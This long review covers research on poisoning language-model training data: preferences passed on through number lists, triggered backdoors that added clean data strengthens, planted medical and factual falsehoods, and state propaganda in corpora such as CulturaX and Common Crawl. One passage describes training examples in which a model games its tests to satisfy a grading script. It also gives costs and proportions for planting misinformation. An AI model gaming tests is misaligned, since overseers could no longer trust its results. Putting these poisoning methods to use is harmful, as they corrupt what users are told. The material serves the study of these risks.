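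Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that needs fewer computing resources, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions the change to each weight matrix can take. The preference transferred most strongly at rank 1, the most restricted setting, and the transfer weakened steadily as the rank increased to 256.

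This was surprising because limits on how far a model can change are a form of regularisation, which developers use to prevent unwanted side effects. Feng and colleagues suggest that a love of cats is a very simple change to a model. A student with plenty of freedom can fit the lists in complicated ways, such as by memorising them, while a restricted student has to find a simple explanation for all of them.

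Penalties on large weight changes had a similar effect, letting a rank-256 adapter pick up the preference from 10,000 lists, which it barely did without them. For selected preference pairs, a stronger DPO penalty for moving away from the original model also increased transfer. The evidence on adapter rank is less consistent for these pairs. Feng and colleagues found more transfer with low-rank adapters than with full fine-tuning, but a LessWrong post, *subliminal learning happens at every rank given the right…*, reports that transfer grew with rank.

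Training on more distinct lists also helped. With 500,000 of them, the preference transferred strongly at every LoRA rank tested and under full fine-tuning. At the higher ranks, repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times did not make up for the lack of variety. The full fine-tuning result contradicts Nief and colleagues' earlier conclusion that subliminal learning was a by-product of LoRA.

A developer therefore can't show that a dataset is safe by fine-tuning one model on it and finding no change, because the next user may choose a different fine-tuning method. Feng and colleagues studied simple preferences, mostly for animals, and suspect that more complicated traits may need less regularisation to transfer well.

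### Whether clean data weakens the poison

Adding clean examples can sometimes strengthen poison, even though it lowers the poison's share of the data. Clarke and colleagues found this in their bird-name experiment and again with number lists. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the same teacher had written for other users without the instruction, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

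The effect also appears when the poison is easy to see. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its tests under a system prompt that told it only to satisfy the grading script. When these examples made up all of the training data, 6.7% of the trained model's answers under that system prompt were harmful or otherwise misaligned. The figure was 15.7% when they made up 20% of the data and ordinary examples made up the rest.

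Clarke and colleagues turned their explanation, that clean examples help the student link the trait to the trigger instead of the task, into a simple regression model. Without clean examples, the student tends to attribute German to the task of continuing lists, which has no effect in a normal conversation. With *m* poisoned and *n* clean examples, the share of the trait that appears when Michael asks a question is

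*T* = 1 / (1 + *b*/*m* + *b*/(*a* + *kn*))

The constants *a* and *b* represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and *b* is much larger than *a*. The factor *k* runs from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poison, to 1, for clean data of exactly the same kind. With the researchers' illustrative values (*a* = 50 and *b* = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, *T* is about 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%.

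All of these settings have a trigger, which was a name in most of them, a system prompt in the test-gaming experiment, and a white patch in a version with images. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from nine versions of the German experiment, the share of German answers fell to 0% in all nine, including some where it had exceeded 90%.

Without a trigger, clean data seems to weaken the poisoning, as one would expect. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier subliminal learning experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, in which the transfer of a bias almost disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. A seller who hides a preference in number lists or paraphrases would therefore need to supply most of that kind of data.

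Poison tied to a subject, such as the negative answers about Biden, may fall in between. Clean answers about Biden would compete with it, but clean answers about other politicians might work more like the lists written for other users, by teaching the model to be negative only about Biden. Yan and colleagues' poisoned models treated comparable subjects almost normally, but nobody has tested whether more clean answers about those subjects would strengthen the slant.

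## False claims: planting medical and factual errors

A planted false fact usually has to compete with more contradicting text in the training data than a planted preference does. The web contains praise for both HP and Epson, and neither view is wrong. But France has only one capital, the corpus names it thousands of times, and text about the French parliament, embassies and railways also implies that it is Paris. Even so, the false factual comparisons that Zhang and colleagues planted survived post-training.

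Honest mistakes also tend to vary, which helped models favour correct answers in Krestnikov's mathematics experiments. If half the pages about a drug give the correct dose and the rest are split equally between five wrong doses, a model that reproduces these frequencies assigns 50% probability to the correct dose and only 10% to each wrong one. If a poisoner makes all the wrong pages give the same dose, the model assigns 50% to each of the two doses.

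In Krestnikov's larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct solution lost its advantage when a model could learn which wrong solution would accompany each problem. The correct solution's share of the probability fell from about 55% to about 43%, although it was still more probable than that particular wrong solution.

### Vaccine misinformation in 0.001% of the tokens

Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted medical errors in the Pile, a public training dataset that includes research papers from PubMed. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. According to TechSpot, about 4.5% of the Pile's documents refer to these 60 topics. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write false articles, replaced some of the real text with them, and trained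 new models on the altered data. One example, described by NYU Langone, the hospital group behind the work, was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

In the first versions, misinformation replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field. The trained models made more errors on the targeted topics and also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted. The researchers judged harm through what Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, call blinded clinical review. Reviewers assess a passage without knowing whether a poisoned model wrote it. Such passages are closer to what a patient would read than mirrored sentences are.

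The researchers then lowered the proportion of poisoned text and planted only vaccine misinformation, using 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content", according to the paper as quoted in Tangermann's *Poison the AI Well*. This could mean 4.8 percentage points or 4.8% more than the clean model's rate, which would be a much smaller effect. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the prompts as adversarial, so ordinary patients' questions might lead to less harm. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained errors at this poison rate, but some of those errors would presumably have occurred without poisoning.

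The poisoning rate was only 0.001%, but all of the poison concerned vaccines. On average, each of the 60 topics accounts for 0.075% of the Pile's documents. If vaccines are a typical topic and the documents about them are of typical length, the planted articles made up about 1.3% of the text on vaccines, and probably a larger share of the text about whether vaccines are dangerous.

Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. They kept the poisoned share of the training data at 0.001%. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned articles rather than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, 2,000 might be enough for the larger model too.

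TechSpot also reports that neither prompt engineering nor instruction tuning, a form of SFT, did much to reduce the harm. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, SFT removed most of a planted preference. Medical falsehoods may be harder to remove than preferences, but the two groups used different post-training data and measures, so their results are only loosely comparable.

### Why medical benchmarks missed it

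The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. One likely reason is that few of the questions concern the poisoned topics. If 1% of a test's questions concern vaccines, and poisoning makes a model get 5% more of those wrong, its total score falls by only 0.05 percentage points. Benchmark questions also tend to be multiple choice, whereas the clinical reviewers read whole passages, in which a model can add unrequested harmful claims.

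A drop in a benchmark score would not prove poisoning either. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model with 9 billion weights on false statements about capital cities, and its score on 14,042 questions covering many school and university subjects fell by 4.39 points. A second model, trained on true statements about the same capitals, lost almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference was within the range of chance. Most of the drop came from the extra training, whether the statements were true or false.

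### Overwriting facts the model already knows

In continual pretraining, false text reaches a model that has already learned the right answer. *Layer of Truth* paired 52 well-known facts with plausible errors, such as naming the tiger instead of the cheetah as the fastest animal, or giving gold's atomic number as 78 instead of 79. The study presented each version in many styles, including news, forum posts and encyclopaedia entries. It then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights, only on these texts, and varied the share that contained the false answer.

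| Share of texts with the false answer | Planted answers | Planted answers among the unambiguous ones, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 27–33% | 39–47% |
| 90% or 100% | 55–64% | 79–91% |

The last column assumes that 30% of answers were ambiguous, the middle of the usual range. On that basis, the false share of the answers roughly followed the false share of the text, as the counting model predicts. Having learned the right answers in pretraining gave the models little protection. (The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 55% for poisoned shares of 50% and up, but the results support it only for 90% and 100%.)

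The models tended to switch to the false answer abruptly, after long stretches of training in which their preferences stayed stable. The researchers suggest that a false association stays latent until the model has seen it often enough. The measure may exaggerate how abrupt the switch is, because it records only which answer is more probable. The log-odds of the true answer could fall steadily for a long time before the recorded answer changes.

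The researchers' figure of 100,000 tokens for the first visible change under full poisoning may be ten times too low. The change came after about 1,000 training steps, each covering four passages of up to 256 tokens, so the model could have seen about a million tokens by then. Even that is a small amount of text, equal to 4,000 passages, or about 77 for each false fact.

The researchers used the logit lens to see where in the network the change happened. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the logit lens converts the internal state after each layer into scores for the next token, as if that layer were the last. The right answer lost its lead mainly in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the network. With 10% poison, it kept an average log-odds lead of 3 to 4 in the late layers. With 100% poison, the average at layer 36 was about −7.3, which corresponds to the false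 answer being about 1,500 times as probable as the right one.

They also copied internal states from an unpoisoned model into the poisoned one, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and late layers again worked best. The late layers' success is weak evidence about where a false fact is stored, because a state copied from just before the output already contains much of the clean model's answer. The repair worked less well the more strongly the poisoned model favoured the falsehood.

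Heavy poisoning left other signs. Early in training, the models defended the false answers fluently, for example by explaining that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, they still gave the false answers, but their explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Scores on a common-sense test fell sharply, far more than after training on unpoisoned text. In Russian, the models also gave fewer right answers, but tended to give ambiguous answers instead of the planted one.

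### How deeply a planted claim holds

A model that repeats a false claim when asked about it directly may not use the claim in any other context. Safety researchers have studied this closely because they plant false facts to test how a model behaves when it holds a certain belief. In their method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, they use a language model to write thousands of documents that treat the claim as true, then train another model on them with ordinary next-token prediction.

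In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models, mostly Llama 3.3 70B, on 24 false claims. They used 40,000 documents per claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a similar procedure with documents of about 500 tokens. At that length, each claim would have received about 20 million tokens. An outsider could hardly obtain such a large share of a training corpus, so the experiment shows how deeply a claim can take hold under favourable conditions.

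One claim was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used the false temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven, described safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimated a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. For most kinds of claim, the model used the planted fact in such tasks, even though the training documents looked nothing like the tasks.

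The researchers then tested whether the model would keep asserting the claims when challenged. They told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the error in a passage that contained the claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation. The model maintained most of the claims, often arguing back with details from the invented documents. When the researchers supplied a claim only through a system prompt, the model often abandoned it in the same debates.

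Longer reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3 32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. In the cake example, its reasoning described 350°F as common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. Models rarely reversed a position that appeared early in their reasoning.

Finally, they used probes, simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal state. Ordinary probes classified most planted claims as true and the real facts they replaced as false. They also trained stricter probes, on a smaller model that contained 20 false and 20 true planted facts, to test for any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and genuine knowledge.

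| Kind of claim | Example | Under challenge | Stricter probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | Held | Missed all of them |
| False event from the period the data covers | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf | Held | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
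| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often collapsed | Detected |

The result for recent events slightly overstates how well the planting worked. The researchers planted the claim that surprising real events had not happened, which an unmodified model often already assumed. If a probe detects a planted claim, that does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be responding to the unusual wording of synthetic documents. The gravity claim gave the clearest sign of a shallow belief. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

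Other researchers have had less success with indirect tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used about 10 million tokens to plant each belief. In early experiments, the models reliably stated the belief when asked but often did not act on it in later tasks.

### Side effects, and how they depend on timing

Planting false facts in a finished chatbot tends to damage it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) planted five false claims in Qwen3 14B in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*. The model's belief in the claims rose from 10 to 93 on a scale of 0 to 100, while its average score on capability tests fell from 79 to 64. The model also became more likely to accept made-up names as real, such as the name of a nonexistent drug, even when they did not appear in the training documents.

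When Nutter and colleagues trained the base model on the same documents and then added the resulting weight changes to the chatbot, belief still reached 82, and capability stayed at 78. So the damage seems to come mostly from training the chatbot further after its post-training is finished, and much less from the false claims themselves.

In another experiment, researchers trained a base model on documents about an AI that cares strongly about animals, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. After post-training, the model still gave about a 95% probability that entities invented for the documents were real, compared with 53% for a model that had not trained on the documents. For unrelated made-up names, the figure rose by only 5 points. Falsehoods planted before post-training might therefore last and cause less of the collateral damage that could alert a developer. However, the experiment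 used a heavy dose of documents on one model, which received far less post-training than a commercial chatbot does.

### From a false answer to a false decision

Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game to measure the gap between stating a falsehood and acting on it. They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, for example that the capital of France is Berlin. In the game, each model faced a board of eight city cards and answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed rule turned the answers into a choice of card, so only the model's answers could change the outcome.

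When the researchers compared the probabilities of the two capitals directly, the models favoured the false one in 96% to 100% of cases. In the game, the false capital was chosen only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. Overall accuracy fell more, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. If some answers point to Paris and others to Berlin, the rule can choose a third city, so a planted claim can cause errors that look unrelated to it.

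A model can also pass the direct test and still make worse decisions. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but the true capital's lead in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

Later training on the true capitals corrected the models' direct answers but not always their decisions. In one experiment, poisoned models trained on false statements in place of the true ones again favoured the true capital at least 96% of the time, but won only 10.8% of games, no better than chance. Clean models given the same extra training won 88.4%. When the false statements had been added alongside the true ones, as an outsider's text would be, the corrected models won 82.7%.

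### A story that outlasts its number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from the posts, which made up 1.76% of a small training run of 256,000 tokens, and asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

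Fifteen of the model's 36 answers contained the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 came from the ten prompts, out of twelve, that did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 included the planted number, 183, and others gave figures such as 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

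To separate the effect of the number from that of the wording, the researchers wrote new passages that combined either figure with either wording. Passages that mentioned arson arrests led to false claims of arrests in 58% of answers when the passages gave the correct figure of 24, and in 67% when they gave 183. Passages that gave 183 but mentioned charges led to no such claims, though 42% of answers repeated the wrong number.

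These are small samples from one model and one set of claims, but they suggest that a model could lose the figure for how many fires a rival's printers had caused and still associate the brand with fires. Someone spreading such a rumour would therefore not need the model to retain any statistic.

### When the text itself says the claim is false

A model may come to believe a false claim even when its training text denies it. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents asserting false claims, including one that the singer Ed Sheeran had won a gold medal. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the average belief rate across six claims rose from 2.5% to 92.4% in a Qwen model. The models still came to believe the claims when the researchers added warnings, either to the whole document or next to particular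 sentences, that the claims were entirely false.

Mayne and colleagues found this effect in every model they tested, and also with claims labelled as fiction. They think training favours solutions in which the model treats the claim as true, and that a model can also learn the denial but easily loses it in further training. The kind of warning seems to matter. In informal follow-up experiments, gabeorosan, a LessWrong user, found that a plain statement that the document was false did little to reduce belief, but attributing the text to a known fiction writer or having a credible expert reject it reduced belief significantly.

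Training on a fact-checking article could therefore make a model more likely to repeat the claim the article debunks. However, fact-checks usually explain what is true instead of repeating the falsehood at length with a notice attached, and nobody appears to have tested whether they have this effect.

### Which falsehoods are easiest to plant

In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a claim's plausibility mattered most, and claims about recent events were the hardest to distinguish from real knowledge. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) similarly suggests that whether a belief holds across contexts depends mainly on its content and less on how the model acquired it.

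How much a false claim conflicts with what a model has already learned is a better measure than how plausible it sounds to a human reader. A gold medal for Ed Sheeran sounds absurd but conflicts with little else the model has learned, whereas an inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with most of physics. A false claim about a drug's approval or a product recall is more like the medal, because the model has learned few other facts that could contradict it.

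*Layer of Truth* reports partly contrary results. Answers about concrete, well-known facts shifted the most, while those about specialised or dated facts were more stable. One possible explanation is that the facts tested were isolated one-word answers and the training text contained little else, so nothing else in it supported the truth. With only 52 facts, the wording of individual questions could also explain much of the difference.

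Vaccines are a harder case for the idea that well-documented subjects are safe from poisoning, since a great deal of accurate text about them exists. But the web already contained a lot of vaccine misinformation, so Alber and colleagues may have strengthened a claim that the models had partly learned. A new falsehood would lack that support, but the training data might also contain less text contradicting it.

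## Propaganda: state media and influence networks in real training data

Researchers planted the false claims in these experiments, but real training data already contains a lot of text that governments wrote or commissioned to persuade people. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced Chinese state media from a public training dataset to the answers of commercial chatbots. Their evidence that such text affects models is fairly strong. The evidence is much weaker for the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites often accused of poisoning AI, because nearly all of it concerns pages that chatbots retrieve when answering rather than text they were trained on.

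### Chinese state media in a public dataset

China's central government sometimes sends newspapers a script to print as news. Waight and colleagues compared two sets of articles with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public dataset derived from Common Crawl. The first set contained about 530,000 articles that followed such scripts, published between 2012 and 2022. The second contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They counted two documents as a match if they shared enough five-word sequences to suggest that one copied the other or both copied a common source.

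About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. The same method matched only 0.13% of the documents to Chinese Wikipedia, about a twelfth as many. (The researchers also give a ratio of 41, but that compares copied text with pages on Wikipedia's own site.)

Most of the matching documents shared some passages with state media but were not reprints. Only 12% came from a known government or news website, and the sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer. Official wording has evidently spread across the Chinese web, so a developer who excluded state news sites would still train on much of it.

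Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of state media in the models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media, gave each model the first ten words of each, and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced a close match for 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they did for common phrases from other Chinese web pages.

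Many of these phrases are slogans that people also repeat outside state media, such as calls to "enhance the Four Consciousnesses". A model that completes one was probably trained on the phrase, but not necessarily on a state newspaper. The models also reproduced some randomly chosen paragraphs from widely printed scripts, which is better evidence that they were trained on the articles.

Messing (2026), one of the researchers, reports that newer models complete far more of the phrases. Changes in the test may explain part of the increase. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the study's companion website, the newer models could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64, and a match anywhere in the answer counted. They were also instructed to continue the text without comment.

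### Training a model on scripted news

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, one on unscripted articles about similar topics from state-controlled newspapers, and one on general Chinese web pages. Each version received up to 64,000 documents and then the same SFT in English. They asked 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with one from a baseline model that had received only the SFT.

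In almost 80% of comparisons in Chinese, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the baseline did, where 50% would mean no difference. The baseline called China an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model said that China was not an autocracy and that its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

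The 80% figure doesn't measure how much more favourable each answer was. It also overstates the effect of the scripts, because the unscripted news and the general web pages made the answers more favourable too, though by less. Some of the shift therefore came from training on Chinese text of any kind.

The slant survived SFT, whereas SFT removed most of the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted in their experiment. But the conditions here made it easier for the scripted news to have a lasting effect. The SFT was in English while the questions were in Chinese, and the model had seen little earlier Chinese text that could counteract the new articles. Waight and colleagues also warn that text seen late in training tends to have more influence, and the scripted news was the last text the model saw before SFT. They repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they don't know how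 closely the training in either experiment resembles that of commercial models.

The scripted articles also changed answers in other languages, including English. The effect was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles, and weaker in Korean. These results suggested a test for commercial models, since a model that has learned from Chinese state media should give more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

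### The same question in two languages

The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. They translated the answers so that the nine research assistants judging them could not tell which language each was originally in. The assistants picked the answer from the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time when the question concerned China, and 52.8% of the time when it did not.

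The researchers then tested more chatbots, using language models as judges. The gap was wider in larger models. The Chinese prompt produced the more favourable answer 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the figures were 72.6% and 84.0%. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so the national press should supply much of the text in that language. They asked four models a total of 4,941 questions about the countries' leaders and institutions. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language favoured the government compared with those in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or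 those in the national language were slightly more critical.

The models in the paper were obsolete by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated the comparison with newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers. The new comparison leaves out questions that a model refused to answer. According to *Cross-National Audit*, another page on the companion site, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so DeepSeek's results are based on fewer questions.

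### Other explanations for the gap

People who write in Chinese may think better of China whether or not the state tells them to. General web text also made Llama's answers more favourable, which fits this explanation, although censorship affects what people post too. Waight and colleagues treat public sentiment as the main alternative explanation to state influence. Their best evidence that sentiment does not fully explain the results is that scripted news had a stronger effect.

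Some languages might also produce a more positive tone on any subject. The researchers checked this by asking about the United States and China in the 37 languages, and the link with press freedom did not appear. Their results also held in most cases when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language.

Post-training is harder to rule out. Developers may write most of their examples in English, and a model that learns from them to mention criticism of a government could do so less reliably in Turkmen. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth and in how much their citizens publish online. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence best explains the combined results. Their argument is persuasive for China, where they have the matching documents, the memorised phrases and a training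 experiment, but for the other 37 countries they have only the correlation.

### Influence without a plan to poison

Waight and colleagues call this influence "conceptually similar to training data poisoning", although it does not require intent. A government that scripts the news for its own citizens adds favourable text to the web, and crawlers collect the same text whether or not the government meant to influence a model. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article about their results, the researchers say they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence the models. Poisoning is usually defined as requiring an aim to change the model, so most state media does not qualify.

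Governments can also remove other people's text, which ordinary poisoners cannot do. Suppose a corpus has 50 documents that praise a government and 50 that criticise it. Under the counting model, adding 50 favourable documents raises the favourable share to 100/150, or 67%. Censoring 25 of the critical documents instead also raises it to 67% (50/75), and doing both raises it to 80% (100/125). A search of the training data can find the added documents but not the censored ones.

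Other institutions can shape models in the same way. In a smaller study of official vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence model output in their countries' languages, which few people would object to.

### State media from 136 countries

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much state media reaches training data in other languages. They searched for pages from state-funded or state-run outlets in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, two public datasets derived from Common Crawl. They found 118 million such pages in 114 languages, then separated editorially independent broadcasters such as the BBC from outlets that a government controls.

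State media makes up a large share of the text in some smaller languages. Multiplying this share by the proportion from controlled outlets gives the last column:

| Language | Pages from state media | State media pages from controlled outlets | All pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
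| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |

The Uyghur figure does not measure Chinese influence alone, because several governments can publish in the same language. The controlled category includes the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, because the database Li and colleagues used reclassified it in 2025.

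State media accounts for only 0.2% of Chinese-language pages, far less than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted official wording wherever it appeared. If official wording spreads as widely in other languages, the figures in the table are too low.

English has so much other text that state media made up just 0.19% of pages in 2025, down from 0.36% in 2013. But controlled outlets' share of those state media pages rose from 39% to 93%, or from 33% to 82% using the outlets' 2022 classifications instead of those from 2025. The last jump, from late 2024, happened mainly because independent broadcasters began to block crawlers, so the controlled outlets' share could rise with little extra publishing.

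The free availability of state media also affects retrieval. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, notes that many large Western news organisations charge for access or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media is free. Chatbots that search the web therefore often link to state media. When Li and colleagues gave models a country's state media to read before answering questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles aimed at foreign readers had the strongest effect.

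### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which is separate from the older news site Pravda.ru, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence AI through the web. It began in April 2022 and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators on about 150 websites in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency, linked the network to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles a year and named the suspected tactic "LLM grooming".

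NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers, according to its report *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Seven weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues ran a similar test on four chatbots and found a rate of only 5% (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025).

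| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published 6 March 2025 | Tested 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false claims, each asked in three ways | 13 questions, each asked eight times per chatbot |
| Wording | Neutral, leading and malicious | Neutral |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Linked to Pravda | 12.4% | 8.2% |

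The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard used three prompts for each claim. One was neutral, one assumed the claim was true, and one requested misinformation, sometimes with instructions designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for the three, so the rate for ordinary questions could be far below 33%. It also counted an answer as misinformation if the chatbot repeated the claim but urged caution.

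One false claim was that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and none of the 32 answers cited Pravda, according to the appendix to their study, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*.

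Wording can't explain all of the difference, because both groups asked whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump. Four of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested said they had and cited Pravda. In the later test, Grok-2 cited Pravda in six of its eight answers, and the other three chatbots never did. The story was only about two weeks old when NewsGuard published its audit. By late April, fact-checkers and NewsGuard had written about it, so a search would have found better sources. UTS (2025), an Australian university, published an informal retest that November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both claims and linked to fact-checks.

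### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, or a lack of reliable text. Their evidence is that the citations depended on how obscure the question was. Each question produced 32 answers:

| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three broad claims that the media had widely debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five claims from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
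| Five very specific claims, most of them found only in Pravda's articles | 160 | 20 (13%) |

They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations on all kinds of questions. But under the counting model, planted text would also work best on obscure subjects. An operator that floods the web with articles on every subject will fill some data voids even without aiming at them. The pattern therefore fits both explanations, and the researchers do not rule out campaigns that target data voids.

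Data voids also don't explain most of the false answers. Only four of the 21 used a Pravda link to support the claim. The percentages Alyukov and colleagues report imply that 14 of the 21 came from Gemini, which never cited Pravda. Gemini may have learned the claims in training, found them on pages it did not cite, or agreed with the claim in the question. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, and 13 questions are too few to estimate how often ordinary users receive false answers.

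Neither audit shows that Pravda changed a model's weights. Many of the chatbots could search the web, and in an audit published on 6 March 2025, one cited an article dated 20 February, which was too recent for a new model to have trained on. NewsGuard says the network infiltrates chatbots' "retrieved data", but then attributes the network's effect to saturated training data, an explanation it did not test.

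### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, looked for the Pravda network in training data. Its *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, reports that Common Crawl held about 40,000 pages from Pravda's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The site gives crawlers a full list of its pages, which makes it easy to copy.

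Nobody has yet shown that a model learned from Pravda's articles. DFRLab tests for this by giving a model the opening of an article and checking whether it can continue the text word for word. The test needs a base model, because chatbots do not reliably continue text. The largest suitable model DFRLab had was Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles.

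The model could reproduce some older propaganda, but not all of it. It reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that promoted the false story of secret US biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times. But the model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 of its pages.

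DFRLab concludes that pages stored in Common Crawl don't necessarily end up in a model's training data. But the failed test doesn't prove that the pages were absent, because models memorise only a small part of their training data, mostly text that is repeated in it. Nor does reproducing the RT article show that the model would assert the article's claims to a user, since a base model can also continue a novel word for word.

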